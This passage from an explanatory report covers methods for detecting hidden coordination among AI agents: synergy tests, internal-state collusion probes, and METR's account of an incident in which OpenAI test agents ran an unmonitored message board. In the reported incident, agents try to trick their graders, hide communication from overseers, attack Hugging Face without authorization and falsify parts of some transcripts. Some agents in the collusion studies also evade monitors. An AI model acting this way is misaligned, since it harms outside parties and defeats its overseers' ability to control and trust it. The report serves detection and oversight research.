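Suppose the group's current error gives 0.6 bits of information about its next error, and each of the ten agents gives 0.04 bits. S is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 bits, which suggests that the group carries information its members lack individually. If each agent instead gives 0.08 bits, S is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 bits. A negative score does not rule out synergy, because information that all ten agents share is subtracted ten times.

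Riedl recalculated the scores on shuffled records to find out what chance would produce. One shuffle mixed up which agent had made which guess. Another shifted the agents' records in time relative to one another, which preserved each agent's habits but broke any alignment between the agents.

Across 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, the combined evidence for synergy was extremely strong (p < 10⁻¹⁶). But only about 3.5% of the individual groups had a p-value below 0.05 on the group-error test, no more than the 5% expected by chance. The method could therefore support a claim about hundreds of similar groups, but an investigator with a record of one group would learn very little from it.

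Riedl also assigned the groups different prompts at random. Some groups got plain instructions, others got a persona for each agent, and the rest got an added instruction to think about what the other agents might do. The guesses of three agents together reliably helped to predict the group's next error only in the last condition. Because the assignment was random, the prompts must have caused the difference between conditions.

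For detecting hidden control, the most important feature of this experiment is that the agents exchanged no messages. No agent could steer another directly, yet the groups showed coordination, which came from the feedback they all received and Riedl's instructions. A positive result on a group of suspect accounts could likewise reflect a shared prompt from one operator or just the same public information. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) uses the study to illustrate how to test whether a group is more than the sum of its parts, which is a different question from who directs it.

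### Detecting collusion from internal activity

Agents collude when they secretly coordinate against the interests of the people they work for. Reading their messages may not reveal this, because they can hide signals in harmless-looking text or actions. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) instead trained a probe that gives each agent a suspicion score based on its internal state. They then combined the scores to decide whether any subgroup was colluding.

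Combining evidence across agents is difficult because nobody knows in advance which agents are colluding. Ten agents can form 1,013 different subgroups of two or more. One approach uses the subgroup that best fits the collusion hypothesis, and another averages over all subgroups. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best in every case.

For example, suppose the suspicion scores of ten honest agents are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One rule raises an alarm if the highest score is unusually high, and another raises an alarm if the sum of all ten scores is unusually high. Both have a 5% false positive rate.

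| Who is colluding | Highest score detects it | Sum of scores detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, each with a mean score of 3 | 89% | 60% |
| All ten agents, each with a mean score of 1 | 45% | 94% |

The first rule works better when a few agents show clear signs, and the second when many show faint ones. An investigator who doesn't know how many agents are colluding has to guess which rule to use, or run both and accept more false alarms.

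Rose and colleagues trained their probes on simulated committee discussions in which some agents had instructions to collude. They then tested the probes, without retraining, on blackjack games in which colluding players passed card-counting information through public signals. On each of four open models, the best method had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. By contrast, Claude Sonnet, reading transcripts with a few examples from the probes' training data, caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs. However, the AUROC figures are for the method that turned out best on each model, and someone using the system on a new case would have to choose a method beforehand.

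The probes transferred only partly to tests in which nobody had told the agents to collude. Rose and colleagues suggest that probes fitted to instructed collusion may not fully capture collusion that arises without instruction. In one such test, the agents mentioned their coordination openly in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so a monitor that reads transcripts would have had little evidence of it. Rose and colleagues also report a later study in which agents knew they were being monitored. The probes still ranked runs well, but the share of collusion they caught at a fixed alarm threshold could fall sharply.

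Other monitors use only behaviour, which makes them more practical for outsiders, who can't read a closed model's internal state. Rose and colleagues mention *SentinelAgent*, which models agents' interactions as a graph, and *Colosseum*, which measures collusion by regret, or how far an outcome falls short of the best available one. Rose and colleagues also cite experiments in which pricing agents settled on high prices without being told to collude, so a suspicious outcome doesn't prove that anyone arranged it.

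### An unmonitored message board

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well they can exploit weaknesses in software. The company launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one isolated. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. Some of these agents discovered they could leave messages for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages.

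METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated for six days at OpenAI with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The main message board began on the evening of 8 July, and 53 agents posted 1,188 messages within three hours. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

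The agents were mostly trying to trick the software they believed would score their work, and they attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about it. No person had ordered the attack. The board was a source of hidden control, in both senses, for the agents that joined in after reading it. OpenAI did not see most of the messages at the time, and nobody had given the agents that wrote them authority over other agents.

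One agent became a particularly active coordinator, sending hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of their work to others. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received assignments that traced back to this coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%. The finding shows only that agents received these assignments, and it is harder to establish whether an assignment changed what they did.

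It is hard to name a single origin for the attack. The agent with the 9 sampled recipients sent some assignments related to the attack but was not one of its main leaders. A different agent had founded the main board and apparently started the search for Hugging Face credentials. Another found working credentials, and yet another became an important coordinator once the attack was under way. A method that identifies only the agent with the most outgoing influence would pick a different one depending on the hour.

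### How the two companies identified the source

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before it knew the source. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said that the attack had been "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". Its staff had used a language model to analyse more than 17,000 logged events, and from this they reconstructed the timeline and determined which credentials the attackers had touched.

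Hugging Face correctly recognised automation from the behaviour in its logs, but those logs covered only its own end of the attack, and it could not name the model behind the agents. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open model without restrictions. METR attributes about 95% of the agents involved to an internal OpenAI research model that had never been available to the public. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its usual safeguards switched off for testing.

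OpenAI explains in its technical report how the connection came to light. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security alert drew its attention to unusual activity in its research systems, which at first seemed unrelated. On 20 July, investigators made these connections:

1. Among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service, OpenAI found credentials for Hugging Face, and it got in touch to warn the company.
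2. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with its own intrusion.
3. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the network name of OpenAI's internal package service.
4. The same outside account appeared in both investigations.

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies the second step as the moment when OpenAI found out that it was responsible. That match alone suggested a link but didn't prove one, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials exposed in public, where anyone else could have found them. OpenAI says only that the match made a link between the two incidents possible. The network name and the shared account were much harder to explain any other way.

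The shared storage account was a different kind of evidence from a correlation in timing. Two unrelated attackers are unlikely to use the same storage account by chance, whereas the four Moltbook accounts that commented 12 seconds apart could have been reacting to the same feed. Both companies had to keep their logs and compare them, but they didn't need a long record or a statistical model. They made the comparison only after OpenAI's own alert.

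### Channels missing from the map

CASPIAN scores a pair of agents only if the system's design allows one to influence the other. OpenAI's design allowed no such influence between the test agents, so an analyst who followed it would have started with no pairs to score. The traffic between the agents could have appeared in the logs as each agent using a tool. Someone would have had to notice that one agent was reading what another had written to recognize the traffic as communication.

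OpenAI did have some warnings. Its agents had been leaving notes for one another in the same service since May, and an internal team had noticed some of this by the end of that month. On 27 June, security staff investigating an alert linked it to an evaluation in which agents were using the service as an improvised message board. They advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not grasp the importance of the communication at the time. The company erased the old messages on 6 July when it replaced the service, and agents started a new board two days later.

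The record was incomplete even afterwards. The main board's part of the service held about 20 million entries, from which METR extracted roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. OpenAI estimated that this covered at least 95% of the unauthorised communication within the service. Agents had also exchanged files through outside services, including Hugging Face. METR believes these carried a small minority of the traffic, but that traffic could still have included an important instruction.

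Even a complete record would have led to many false links, as a broad search by flow correlation would. The 1,200 agents form about 1.4 million ordered pairs, so a test that wrongly linked one pair in 1,000 would report around 1,400 false links. The CASPIAN paper also describes its matrix calculation as negligible for small and moderate teams, but the worst-case computation grows with the cube of the number of agents. Going from 10 agents to 1,200 would multiply it by up to 1.7 million.

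### Agents that behave alike

Many statistical tests treat agents as independent unless one influences another. Nearly all of OpenAI's test agents ran on the same model, many had similar tasks, and OpenAI started them in batches. They could therefore reach the same idea without influencing one another.

METR reports that on 9 July, an agent set up a personal mailbox on the board and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent set up a similar one. The second agent's written reasoning suggests that it came up with the idea independently, because the main list of messages had grown too long, but someone with only the timestamps would reasonably conclude that it had copied the first. The earliest clear case of copying that METR found came later, when an agent looked at another's mailbox and decided to make one like it.

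A large share of the agents also stopped at the same moment, around 01:30 on 12 July, including the most important coordinators of the attack. METR thinks an outside process probably shut them down, because the agents had not discussed any such deadline. In a record of activity alone, a simultaneous stop could look like a coordinated decision to withdraw.

At other times, agents clearly did influence one another. They quoted messages from the board in their reasoning, replied to the senders by name and changed their plans as a result. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined the attack. Influence can be established even when agents share a model, but the most persuasive evidence came from reading what they had written before they acted. Measuring how closely their behaviour matched would have been less informative.

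### Records that may be wrong

Every method in this section also relies on accurate logs. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, though these cases were small tests.

Names on the message board were also unreliable, because any agent could post under any name. One agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. On 13 July, agents began to sign messages cryptographically, and at least 19 posted the public keys needed to check their signatures. Together they sent 429 signed messages, a tiny fraction of the total, and at least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

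METR could trace almost any message to the transcript of the agent that wrote it, so two separate records supported each attribution and METR didn't have to rely on names. An outsider who could see only the board could not have made this check. In a random sample of 100 messages, the tracing indicated that the agents in METR's collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity.

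The timing was less certain because the transcripts included approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR reconstructed the missing times and checked its method against 20 exact times supplied by OpenAI. The results were precise enough to describe how the attack developed over hours, but a Granger analysis of agents that answer one another within seconds would need much greater precision.

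METR also had roughly 1,300 transcripts, most of them too long to read in full, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. Some of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. METR found that its analysis agents made mistakes, sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, and in one case missed a large amount of data. METR noticed no deliberate deception but was not confident that it would have detected any.

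Replaying decisions could have shown whether particular messages caused agents to join the attack. METR could not replay most of the decisions because OpenAI had deactivated the research model and blocked access to it after the incident.
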